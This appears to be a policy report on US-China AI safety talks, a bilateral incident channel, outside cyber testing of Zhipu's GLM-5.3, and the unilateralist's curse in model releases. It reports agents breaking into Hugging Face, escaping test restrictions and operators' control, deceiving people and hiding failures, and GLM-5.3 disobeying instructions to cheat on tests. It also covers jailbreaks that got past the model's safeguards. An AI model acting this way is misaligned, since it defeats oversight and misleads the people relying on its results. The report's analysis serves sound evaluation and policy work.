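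Meeting the same people repeatedly takes patience, but it lets participants compare what someone predicted last year with what that person's company then did. Ryan Hass, who has spent seven years in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that some meetings seem to make no progress and others suddenly make a lot. His colleague R. David Edelman thought it significant to hear from Beijing that the Chinese government could not keep up with AI. American officials often say this about their own government, but Chinese participants have more to lose by admitting it.

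Participants can then tell others what they learned. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommends that organisers consider publishing a summary afterwards, because it can create common knowledge, where each side knows the other is worried and knows that the other knows it. Without common knowledge, American and Chinese developers might both skip a costly precaution that both would prefer to take, because each expects the other to skip it.

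### What stops people from saying more

Off-the-record rules help people speak freely, but they also hide which developer is worried, the fact that matters most here. Under the Chatham House rule, which Guest and colleagues suggest, participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. An OpenAI researcher could tell her colleagues that someone from a Chinese company was alarmed by its biology tests, but not that the company was Moonshot. Because a risk judgment belongs to one developer and one model, her colleagues still wouldn't know whether to worry about Moonshot's model, Kimi.

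Senior academics can speak more freely than company staff, but they often know less about the companies. Some have good connections. Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, was president of Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua. But a professor can't explain what DeepSeek found in last month's tests unless somebody at DeepSeek has told him, and that person may have asked him to keep it quiet.

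Professors can't commit a company to anything either. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants understand how little influence each of them has. Otherwise, an American might lose trust in a Chinese scientist who sincerely argued for caution if the scientist's institute then did the opposite.

They also expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans on average, which may limit what they can say and affects how foreigners interpret them. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons during the Cold War were in a similar position. Those conferences were still worth attending, but a listener had to work out whether a scientist was expressing his own fear, his government's policy, or, as presumably happened sometimes, both.

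Outsiders may accuse people who attend these meetings of helping an adversary, and officials may think they are conducting foreign policy without permission. Chinese technology companies seemed wary of these risks when they refused to meet advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. But those advisers work for a commission that often recommends tougher policies on China, so the companies may simply have expected a hostile meeting.

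China's reported travel limits keep some people from attending meetings, and the Entity List restricts what Americans may tell Zhipu. Delegates from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations asked the U.S. government to make it easier for Chinese AI scholars to get visas for conferences. Guest and colleagues suggest meeting in places such as Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both the United States and China.

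### What developers could discuss safely

Even if its staff have visas and permission, a developer might worry that they would reveal sensitive information. Guest and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describe two such risks. Participants might explain how to build more dangerous systems or reveal how capable their country's systems already are.

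The line between safety and capability isn't always clear. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both easier to steer and more useful to whoever has it. Participants can also reveal capabilities by accident when describing their company's research. Some might do it on purpose because they think frankness builds trust.

Guest and Williams list topics that participants could discuss with little danger of either kind. Several of these topics would help one developer understand how another sees risk.

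| Low-risk topic | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Lessons from testing for dangerous abilities and from red-teaming | Whether the developer has really run such tests, and how much effort it put into them |
| Red lines for developing and releasing models | Which results would stop a release |
| Ways that a catastrophic accident or misuse could happen | Which dangers the developer finds plausible |
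| Methods for testing whether a model could evade oversight | Whether the developer takes loss of control seriously enough to study it |

The list leaves out the current state of a particular unreleased model. A manager can safely say that she expects AI to become hard to control within two years. If she adds that her reason is something her newest model did this week, she has revealed a capability. She can therefore convey her general outlook much better than her judgment of the model she is about to release.

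Red lines partly get around this problem. A company can say it would keep a model's weights private if the model helped novices complete a certain share of the steps in making a pathogen. It doesn't have to say how its latest model scored. Its rivals would then know how much risk it accepts, which is the main thing missing from Chinese developers' disclosures. The company would also have something to lose by ignoring the line later, since people who had heard it would remember.

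Hiding capabilities may not make everyone safer. Companies may race hardest when they overestimate how far ahead their rivals are. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of technology races. In the older one, more information about rivals' capabilities makes a disaster more likely, but in the newer one this happens only if a small lead in performance greatly raises a competitor's chance of winning. Both models make strong assumptions, for example that a developer behaves like a single rational actor, so Guest and Williams think national security is a better reason for caution than the fear of speeding up the race.

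### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. An American spokesperson quoted by SecurityWeek called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the two sides had described how each approached AI safety. The Chinese account on gov.cn was just as polite and emphasised the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

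The Americans brought technology specialists, while the Chinese mostly brought diplomats. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included some of the government's most senior technology officials. Geopolitechs inferred that Washington wanted a professional exchange about AI risk, while Beijing treated the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, much as it had treated talks on climate change.

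The attempt produced no joint statement, cooperation project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Hass, a former White House official, called it "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude from this that each country should send senior officials together with real technical experts.

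Three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 brought the subject back.

| Meeting | What the governments announced | What they left open in public |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | They will hold an official dialogue on AI | The agenda and the participants |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round by November, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and what follows an alert |
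| Shenzhen, November | According to Bessent, humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | How either military will apply this |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's short, general confirmation of the May agreement. Stanford's DigiChina project consulted specialists afterwards for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they were unsure how promising the new channels were.

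The first exchange was added to trade talks in New York on 20 September. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to discuss the economy, and the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Their seniority helps if they want to make a deal, but none of the three is known for understanding how a model might escape its developers' control.

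The governments announced the September agreement in different words. The White House said it had created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that both leaders had agreed to use this term, which Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called the technology artificial intelligence. The difference may be harmless, but Americans who hear that China has joined talks on superintelligence could easily overestimate how much it concerns Beijing.

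### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. In November, Bessent described it as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident. Events from 2026 show why the definition matters. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American company, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment. A rule limited to attacks that reach the other country would cover neither. American developers also found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. That wasn't an accident, but Chinese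 banks might care more about those weaknesses than about either of the other events.

Stan writes that before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats. That would be a high threshold, and an official would have to decide that an event had passed it before sending an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel.

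Another limit is that governments can use the channel to share only what companies have told them. In 2025, Zhipu had a written policy of notifying a regulator about unacceptable risks, but OpenAI and xAI had no equivalent. OpenAI has since had to report a good deal to the US government, but if a government learns of an accident late, its warning to the other government will be delayed too.

If the channel works, each alert will show what the sender thought was serious enough to admit. The alerts would be useful evidence of how governments judge risk, but weaker evidence of how developers do. A long silence would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no serious incidents had happened, that no company had reported one, or that officials had chosen not to pass on a report.

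Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest adding regular meetings modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The model is sensible, but the military meetings haven't always survived political crises. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

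### Shenzhen, and the missing companies

Nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would bring the official talks much closer to developers' decisions than anything announced before.

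Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an economic summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, but he described no exchange of testing methods (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

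The agreement extends the idea from Lima beyond nuclear weapons. This could matter a great deal in a war, but it has little bearing on whether DeepSeek or Anthropic thinks its next model is safe to release. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said keeping America's lead was the best defence against them.

The leaders' remarks were no easier to reconcile. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That limit should allow an exchange of testing methods, but probably not a shared rule on when to stop a release.

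Companies have no announced role in the talks. Neither the White House summary that Stan quotes nor Xinhua's report gives them one. Edelman explains that "intergovernmental" usually means companies aren't invited, which is awkward for a technology that companies invented and control. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, was at the summits in Beijing and Washington, but his company sells chips and doesn't decide when a frontier model is safe.

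Proposals for developers to share safety data with each other have not been carried out. American companies would have legal reasons to hesitate. They already face a lawsuit alleging that their public agreement about slowing down is illegal, and private talks with Chinese rivals would give the plaintiffs more to ask about. Zhipu would be an especially difficult partner because it is on the Entity List, although its leaders have said more about loss of control than those of any other Chinese developer.

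Developers could start with a small exchange. Anthropic has published an account of its misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and a Chinese developer could respond with a similar account of its own. Each would learn that the other was looking for such faults, without either having to describe an unreleased model.

### Talking without trust

Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Beijing won't negotiate over AI safety in good faith. If he is right, the United States might give something up in return for promises China doesn't intend to keep. Guest and Williams mention a related American complaint, that Washington has to make concessions just to get a meeting.

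The Geneva talks fit this argument but are weak evidence for it. A government that mainly wanted to look responsible, or to bargain over chips, might well have sent diplomats and praised the United Nations. But a worried Chinese government might also have sent diplomats, because foreign ministries normally handle talks with other governments. Washington put its treasury secretary in charge in 2026, and that does not show that the Americans were insincere.

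Beijing has its own suspicions. In July, former American officials defended the renewed talks to sceptics in Washington as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read this would have good reason not to send technical experts.

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, wants the two countries to work on safety in parallel, with limited exchanges between them. Each would test its own models and build its own safeguards because it needs them anyway. Neither would have to hold back in return for the other's promise to do the same. If a Chinese description of its safety testing turned out to be false, the United States would lose little, provided it hadn't relaxed its own precautions because of that description.

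McGuire's argument is therefore much stronger against a treaty than against an exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander would make the exchange safer still by keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda, so that a bad-faith participant has less to gain. Tsinghua CISS suggests starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals, especially in cyberattacks and biology, because the two countries' interests are closest there. This is the easiest place to begin, but it would postpone discussion of each side's views on loss of control, where outsiders have more trouble reading Chinese developers.

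Such an exchange is safe partly because neither side has to rely on what the other says, but for the same reason neither may learn much. A delegate may lose nothing by exaggerating his country's safety work. The exchange would be more informative if it included things the listener could check. For example, an American who receives a Chinese test of whether models resist shutdown can run it on her own company's models and on any Chinese model with open weights. If the test is careful and finds real problems, somebody in China has probably thought hard about them.

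## Can outside testing reveal what a developer believes?

American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and study it without a translator, a visa or the developer's permission. Chinese testers have less access because the leading American developers keep their models' weights private.

A test result describes a model, but to learn about the people who released it, an outsider also has to know what they had seen by then, what they expected to happen and what they thought the release was worth. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a good case for seeing how much of this outsiders can work out, because Zhipu said publicly that the model's hacking ability called for caution, and at least four outside organisations published tests of that ability within about nine weeks of the weights' release.

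### What the tests of GLM-5.2 measured

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and safeguard tests measure how easily someone can get it to do something harmful. Zhipu released the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, evaluated it within nine days, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI published a fuller report in July.

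CAISI's browser test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. The model must build the most powerful attack it can on each flaw and gets partial credit for each step towards taking control of the program. Across its cyber tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

To measure safeguards, CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, then repeated them with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Unlike these requests, the ten attack-building tasks that it never refused state no malicious purpose.

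Zhipu's managers may not have noticed this gap, or they may have deliberately left it because security researchers also build attacks to prove that a flaw is real. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because guardrails kept American models from helping. So carelessness and a deliberate choice to serve defenders could produce the same low refusal rate.

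Tests of downloaded weights can also miss some of a company's precautions. CAISI warned that tests of Zhipu's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards. If Zhipu had put most of its effort into screening customers' requests, CAISI would have missed that work. In the same safeguard tests, the American models had their developers' filters switched on. The comparison fairly measures what an attacker could get from each model, but it may understate how hard Zhipu tried.

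Zhipu had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment, which reported that the model had refused none of the attack-building tasks. Zhipu's managers could read this finding from then on, and they would have had to ignore a public American government report to be unaware of it when they released the next model.

### Two weeks in August

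Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as Zhipu scaled up the later stages of training. Zhipu measured the new model's score on ExploitBench at 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. The two share the same base model, so the whole gain came from later training.

The surprise must have been about the speed, because Zhipu had wanted the ability. Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments. Moonshot and Tencent would both limit their models' cyber abilities or training data that autumn.

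Zhipu then held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

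Zhipu described three layers of protection. Filters outside the model screened requests, a second system checked what users were trying to do while the model worked, and the model itself was trained to refuse dangerous tasks. According to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, Zhipu said that only the model's own training would still offer protection once the weights were public. In a post on X, Zhipu acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model.

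Zhipu had outside help with testing before the release. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners. Together they found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of at least medium severity. These flaws were in other people's software, so the count shows how well the model finds weaknesses but is little evidence of how well it resists misuse.

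The delay probably cost Zhipu little. Subscribers to its coding service could use GLM-5.3 from the day of the announcement, as SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports. Zhipu at first limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Everyone else who wanted the model during those two weeks had to pay Zhipu for it.

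Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on the evening of 28 August. The licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This requirement would cover large cloud companies but not criminal gangs, which would presumably ignore the licence anyway.

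### What outsiders found

Outside tests supported Zhipu's claims about GLM-5.3's abilities. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag on Epoch AI's index. Japan's AI Safety Institute reached much the same conclusion as Zhipu, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

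Zhipu's figures for older models are also consistent with CAISI's. Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4 percent on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 21.4. The small difference could easily come from how each ran the test. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, Zhipu listed 32.2 percent, which matches CAISI's published score, so it may have copied the American government's number.

Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

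In other tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A tester who counts only correct answers can therefore overestimate a model's ability and miss its disobedience. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) makes clear that these tests were separate from the simulated attacks, so the cheating doesn't mean that the attacks were fake.

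Zhipu's engineers seem to have expected some cheating. According to the footnotes to their model card, they removed certain information and blocked most websites during cyber tests "to prevent the agent from cheating". Such a footnote is direct evidence of what a developer had thought about, which outsiders can't get by testing the finished model. But it is weak evidence that the developer was alarmed, because careful testers take such precautions with any model.

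AsiaOne also cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, though agents at American companies had. Tests of released models can't show whether there was no escape or one went unreported, because an escape would most likely happen inside the company, before release.

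### Anthropic's report on a competitor

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. These rates, 12 and 14 percent, are much lower than Zhipu's 54.4 because they count only complete attacks.

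Anthropic's staff also simulated attackers using simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. The attacks succeeded between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and had significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, though it added that defenders could benefit too.

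Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu had presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the kind of restricted access Mythos has. A dangerous Chinese model also helps Anthropic's case for chip controls. Anthropic's staff also chose the test techniques, and they may already have hardened Claude against the ones they know best. Still, a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to announce that a free model nearly matched one it had considered too dangerous to sell widely.

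Other testers back up part of the report. Irregular saw no refusals of offensive tasks, and CAISI had seen none in the attack-building tests of GLM-5.2. Only Anthropic reported the range of 64 to 100 percent.

The phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is a judgment rather than a measurement. Zhipu built safeguards, but said beforehand that most wouldn't survive the release of the weights. Anthropic found that attackers could usually get past GLM-5.3's defences. Both accounts can be true. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 to misuse it has to get past only the model itself, without the additional filters that Anthropic uses to protect Claude.

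The 证券时报 article appeared the day after Anthropic's report and quoted no reply from Zhipu. It repeated Zhipu's August description of its three layers of protection. It also softened Anthropic's main charge, describing GLM-5.3 as different from other frontier models because Zhipu had chosen to open-source it. But it quoted the passage on "lax" safeguards in full. A month later, Zhipu didn't immediately respond when journalists asked about Irregular's findings.

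### What did Zhipu think it was releasing?

Nobody seriously disputes that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking and that its refusals are weak, but at least four different judgments by Zhipu's managers could have led them to release it.

| What the managers may have believed | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real, but defenders would gain more than attackers | The delay, the testing partners and Zhipu's argument for sharing defensive tools | Defenders got only two weeks' head start |
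| The release added little danger, because stronger models already existed | American models scored more than 20 points higher on ExploitBench | Those models are closed, so their developers can cut off an attacker |
| The main risk was to Zhipu's reputation and sales | Subscribers could use the model throughout, and security was becoming a big business for Zhipu | Zhipu volunteered that it would lose control of the model |
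| The model's refusals would hold up | Zhipu spent two weeks strengthening its safeguards | CAISI had reported weak refusals in July, and simple techniques were enough for Anthropic |

Zhipu is unlikely to have greatly overestimated its safeguards. A two-week review should begin with simple techniques, and if Zhipu's testers tried them, they probably got results similar to Anthropic's. However, they may have tested the model with its outer filters on, which would have made the safeguards look stronger than they are against someone who has the weights.

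Commercial motives explain a good deal of this, because saying that a model is almost too dangerous to release is good publicity, as sceptics had already said about Mythos. By mid-September, according to 证券时报, 100 security companies had connected GLM models to their products, and Zhipu said security was the first industry to bring it large-scale revenue. But the launch itself didn't impress investors, and KrASIA reports that Zhipu's shares fell 3.6 percent that day.

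Zhipu's own explanation, as Baptista and Chen report it, was that defenders such as open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control them. Anthropic could similarly claim that its slower approach helps defenders, because the organisations that received Mythos Preview early found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models spread. Two weeks is short compared with the 90 days that Google's security researchers normally give software makers to fix a flaw before publishing it.

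The length of the delay is also a clue to how much the review could have changed. Zhipu said it would take about two weeks, and the weights came out on the fourteenth day. A review that might have ended with the weights staying private would have been harder to schedule. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Zhipu's approach as "temporary guardrails", in contrast to OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. But Zhipu could have set a target date and been ready to miss it, so it would be unfair to conclude that the review was for show.

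Zhipu's managers were most likely worried about hacking, but not enough to give up an open release that they wanted for commercial reasons and perhaps on principle. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that they believe their public statements about AI risk than it first seems. Zhipu gave up little by waiting, and the delay addressed the danger of criminals getting a hacking tool, whereas the most striking of those statements were about losing control of AI.

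Zhipu could clear up much of this by publishing how often its testers got past the model's refusals before and after the two-week review, and what rate would have led it to keep the weights private. Outsiders can't make the before-and-after comparison themselves because Zhipu never published the pre-review weights.

### Tests by Chinese organisations

Chinese organisations also test frontier models, but only some of them include American ones. CAISI could run its capability tests on American models with their outer filters switched off, but no Chinese tester has announced a similar arrangement with an American developer. A Chinese test of Claude's hacking ability may therefore give a low score partly because Anthropic's filters blocked the attempt.

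Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform regularly compares American and Chinese models. When it launched in November 2025, it covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, it tested models separately for dangerous capabilities and safety, and combined the results in a risk index. The index rises as a model becomes more capable and falls as the model gets better at refusing harmful requests or behaving honestly.

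An index of this kind is useful for tracking danger but hard to use for judging developers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the index were a model's capability score multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it accepts. A strong model that scored 80 and accepted 10 percent of requests would get 8, as would a weak model that scored 20 and accepted 40 percent. The first developer has probably worked hard on safeguards. The second may have done very little, or may have reasonably thought that a weak model didn't need more. An outsider should look at capability and acceptance rate separately.

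In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. Developers may be working on the dangers that regulators and customers notice first. But it may just be easier to train a model to refuse a request than to stop it from deceiving its operators, in which case the trend would not show what developers care about.

Version 2.0 of the platform came out on 19 July at China's main AI conference. In August, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. New versions of a platform often bring new tests, so unless Concordia AI also rescored the older models, part of the rise may come from changes in the tests.

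Shanghai AI Lab, which trains its own models, has gone beyond measuring risk and published a rule for when to stop. The Chinese industry's commitments contain no such rule. The lab's July 2025 framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red model, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

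A technical report from the same month applied the framework to American and Chinese models in seven areas, and every model was in the green or yellow zone in each. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out yellow for most of them in biology and chemistry. The results gave no sign that one country's models were much more dangerous than the other's, but they are well over a year old and don't cover GLM-5.3 or Mythos.

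CAICT's results are the hardest to use because most of them are anonymous. In July 2025 it evaluated the safety of 15 coding models, of which nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but did not identify the models behind most of the results. If every model were equally likely to be high-risk, there would be an 86 percent chance that Alibaba made at least one of the two high-risk models, but only because it made most of the models tested.

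CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate that rose by 200 percent under certain attacks. The developer presumably knows the model was its own. Its rivals in both countries can't tell whether the finding concerns them, and they can't see how the developer responded, which would be the most useful evidence of its views.

CAICT planned to run its 2026 round of tests in June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whose interview ChinAI summarises, says that China's frontier AI regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

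| Source of tests | American models included? | How it compares the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | Yes | Scores each model on the same risk indices |
| Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report | Yes | Places each model in the same green, yellow and red zones |
| CAICT's 2025 coding tests | No | Makes no comparison |

### Grading the companies

Scorecards grade a company's safety practices as a whole, so they seem to reveal more about its attitude than tests of a single model do. The best-known scorecard covering both countries is the Future of Life Institute's index. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C-plus and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu and xAI each got a D, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D-minus. Three of the five American companies scored well above the Chinese ones, but xAI and Meta scored in the same range as them.

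These grades depend heavily on what a company publishes or tells the institute. Both Chinese companies in the summer 2025 edition failed. The institute noted that it had graded them on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. A company that reported everything to a ministry and nothing to the public would get a poor grade even if it was very worried about AI risk.

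Zhipu rose from an F to a D between the two 2025 editions. Its managers may have become more careful, or the company may have given the graders more information. The latest edition, from July 2026, came too early to cover GLM-5.3, Tencent's system card or DeepSeek's commissioned tests.

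## How much does it matter that the two sides cannot read each other?

Knowing what a rival fears helps only if someone would act differently because of it. One well-known theory implies that developers would release fewer dangerous models if they compared their judgments. Another theory, which concerns a different kind of information, suggests that sharing it can make a disaster more likely.

### The most optimistic developer decides

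Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, goes ahead, and changes the climate for everyone. This could happen even if all twenty governments cared only about the common good and had no bias towards acting, because one mistaken estimate is enough. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, give a real case from biology, in which one team synthesised and published the horsepox genome although other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse.

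*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) introduces the curse by comparing it to a similar problem in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and therefore often pays too much. Likewise, the developer that releases a risky model is probably the one that most underestimated the danger. The problem is worse when nobody can undo the release, as with open weights.

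An invented example shows how much comparing judgments could help. Suppose three American and two Chinese developers could each release a similar model, whose true value to the world is −1. Each developer estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero.

A developer acting alone wrongly releases the model when its error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9 percent of the time, and holds back the other 84.1 percent of the time. The chance that all five developers hold back is 0.841⁵, or about 42 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 58 percent.

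Averaging reduces the errors, because the average of n independent estimates has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If the three American developers share their estimates and act on the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.58 and they release the model 4.2 percent of the time. If the two Chinese developers do the same, the figures are 0.71 and 7.9 percent. The chance that both groups hold back is 0.958 × 0.921, or about 88 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 12 percent. If all five developers average their estimates, the standard deviation is 0.45 and the chance of release is about 1.3 percent.

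Most of the improvement comes from developers comparing estimates within their own country, which American developers don't do systematically either. But comparing them between the two countries as well cuts the remaining danger to about a ninth. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that if each country sets its own laws for a danger that crosses borders, the country with the most favorable view of the risky step is the most likely to allow it.

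### What happens when the assumptions fail

American and Chinese developers are unlikely to make independent errors, because their researchers read many of the same papers and use some of the same tests. A test that models have learned to recognise could mislead developers in both countries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90 percent of people take their opinion from one guru, so their agreement looks like overwhelming support but reflects only one person's judgment.

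Suppose that half the variance of each developer's error comes from a mistake they all share. The benefit of comparing estimates is then much smaller:

| How the developers decide | Chance of release, independent errors | Chance of release, half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 58% | 41% |
| Each country averages | 12% | 18% |
| All five average | 1.3% | 10% |

Even when errors are half shared, comparing estimates between the two countries prevents almost half of the mistakes that remain after each country has averaged its own estimates. It would prevent more if the American developers shared one blind spot and the Chinese developers another. The language barrier and lack of contact may help keep their mistakes different, which would make a foreign judgment more valuable to anyone who could get it.

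The example also assumes that all five developers want the same thing. In reality, the developer that releases a model gets the revenue, while everyone shares the danger. Suppose one developer expects a private gain worth 1.5 on the same scale, so it releases the model whenever its estimate is above −1.5. Using only its own estimate, it releases the model 69 percent of the time. Using the average of all five independent estimates, it releases it 87 percent of the time, because it can be more confident that its gain outweighs the harm.

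Knowing more about Anthropic's fears might have changed Zhipu's decision to release GLM-5.3's weights if Zhipu had underestimated the danger, but not if it cared more about sales or about giving defenders better tools.

Developers might also lie. If one of the five inflated its reported estimate by 5, the average would rise by 1 and the group would release the model half the time. A developer could also exaggerate the danger so that its rivals hold back, as some Chinese observers suspect Anthropic of doing. Bostrom and colleagues point out that voting is harder to manipulate than averaging. With honest votes, a majority of the five would favour release about 3 percent of the time, rising to about 12 percent if one developer always voted yes.

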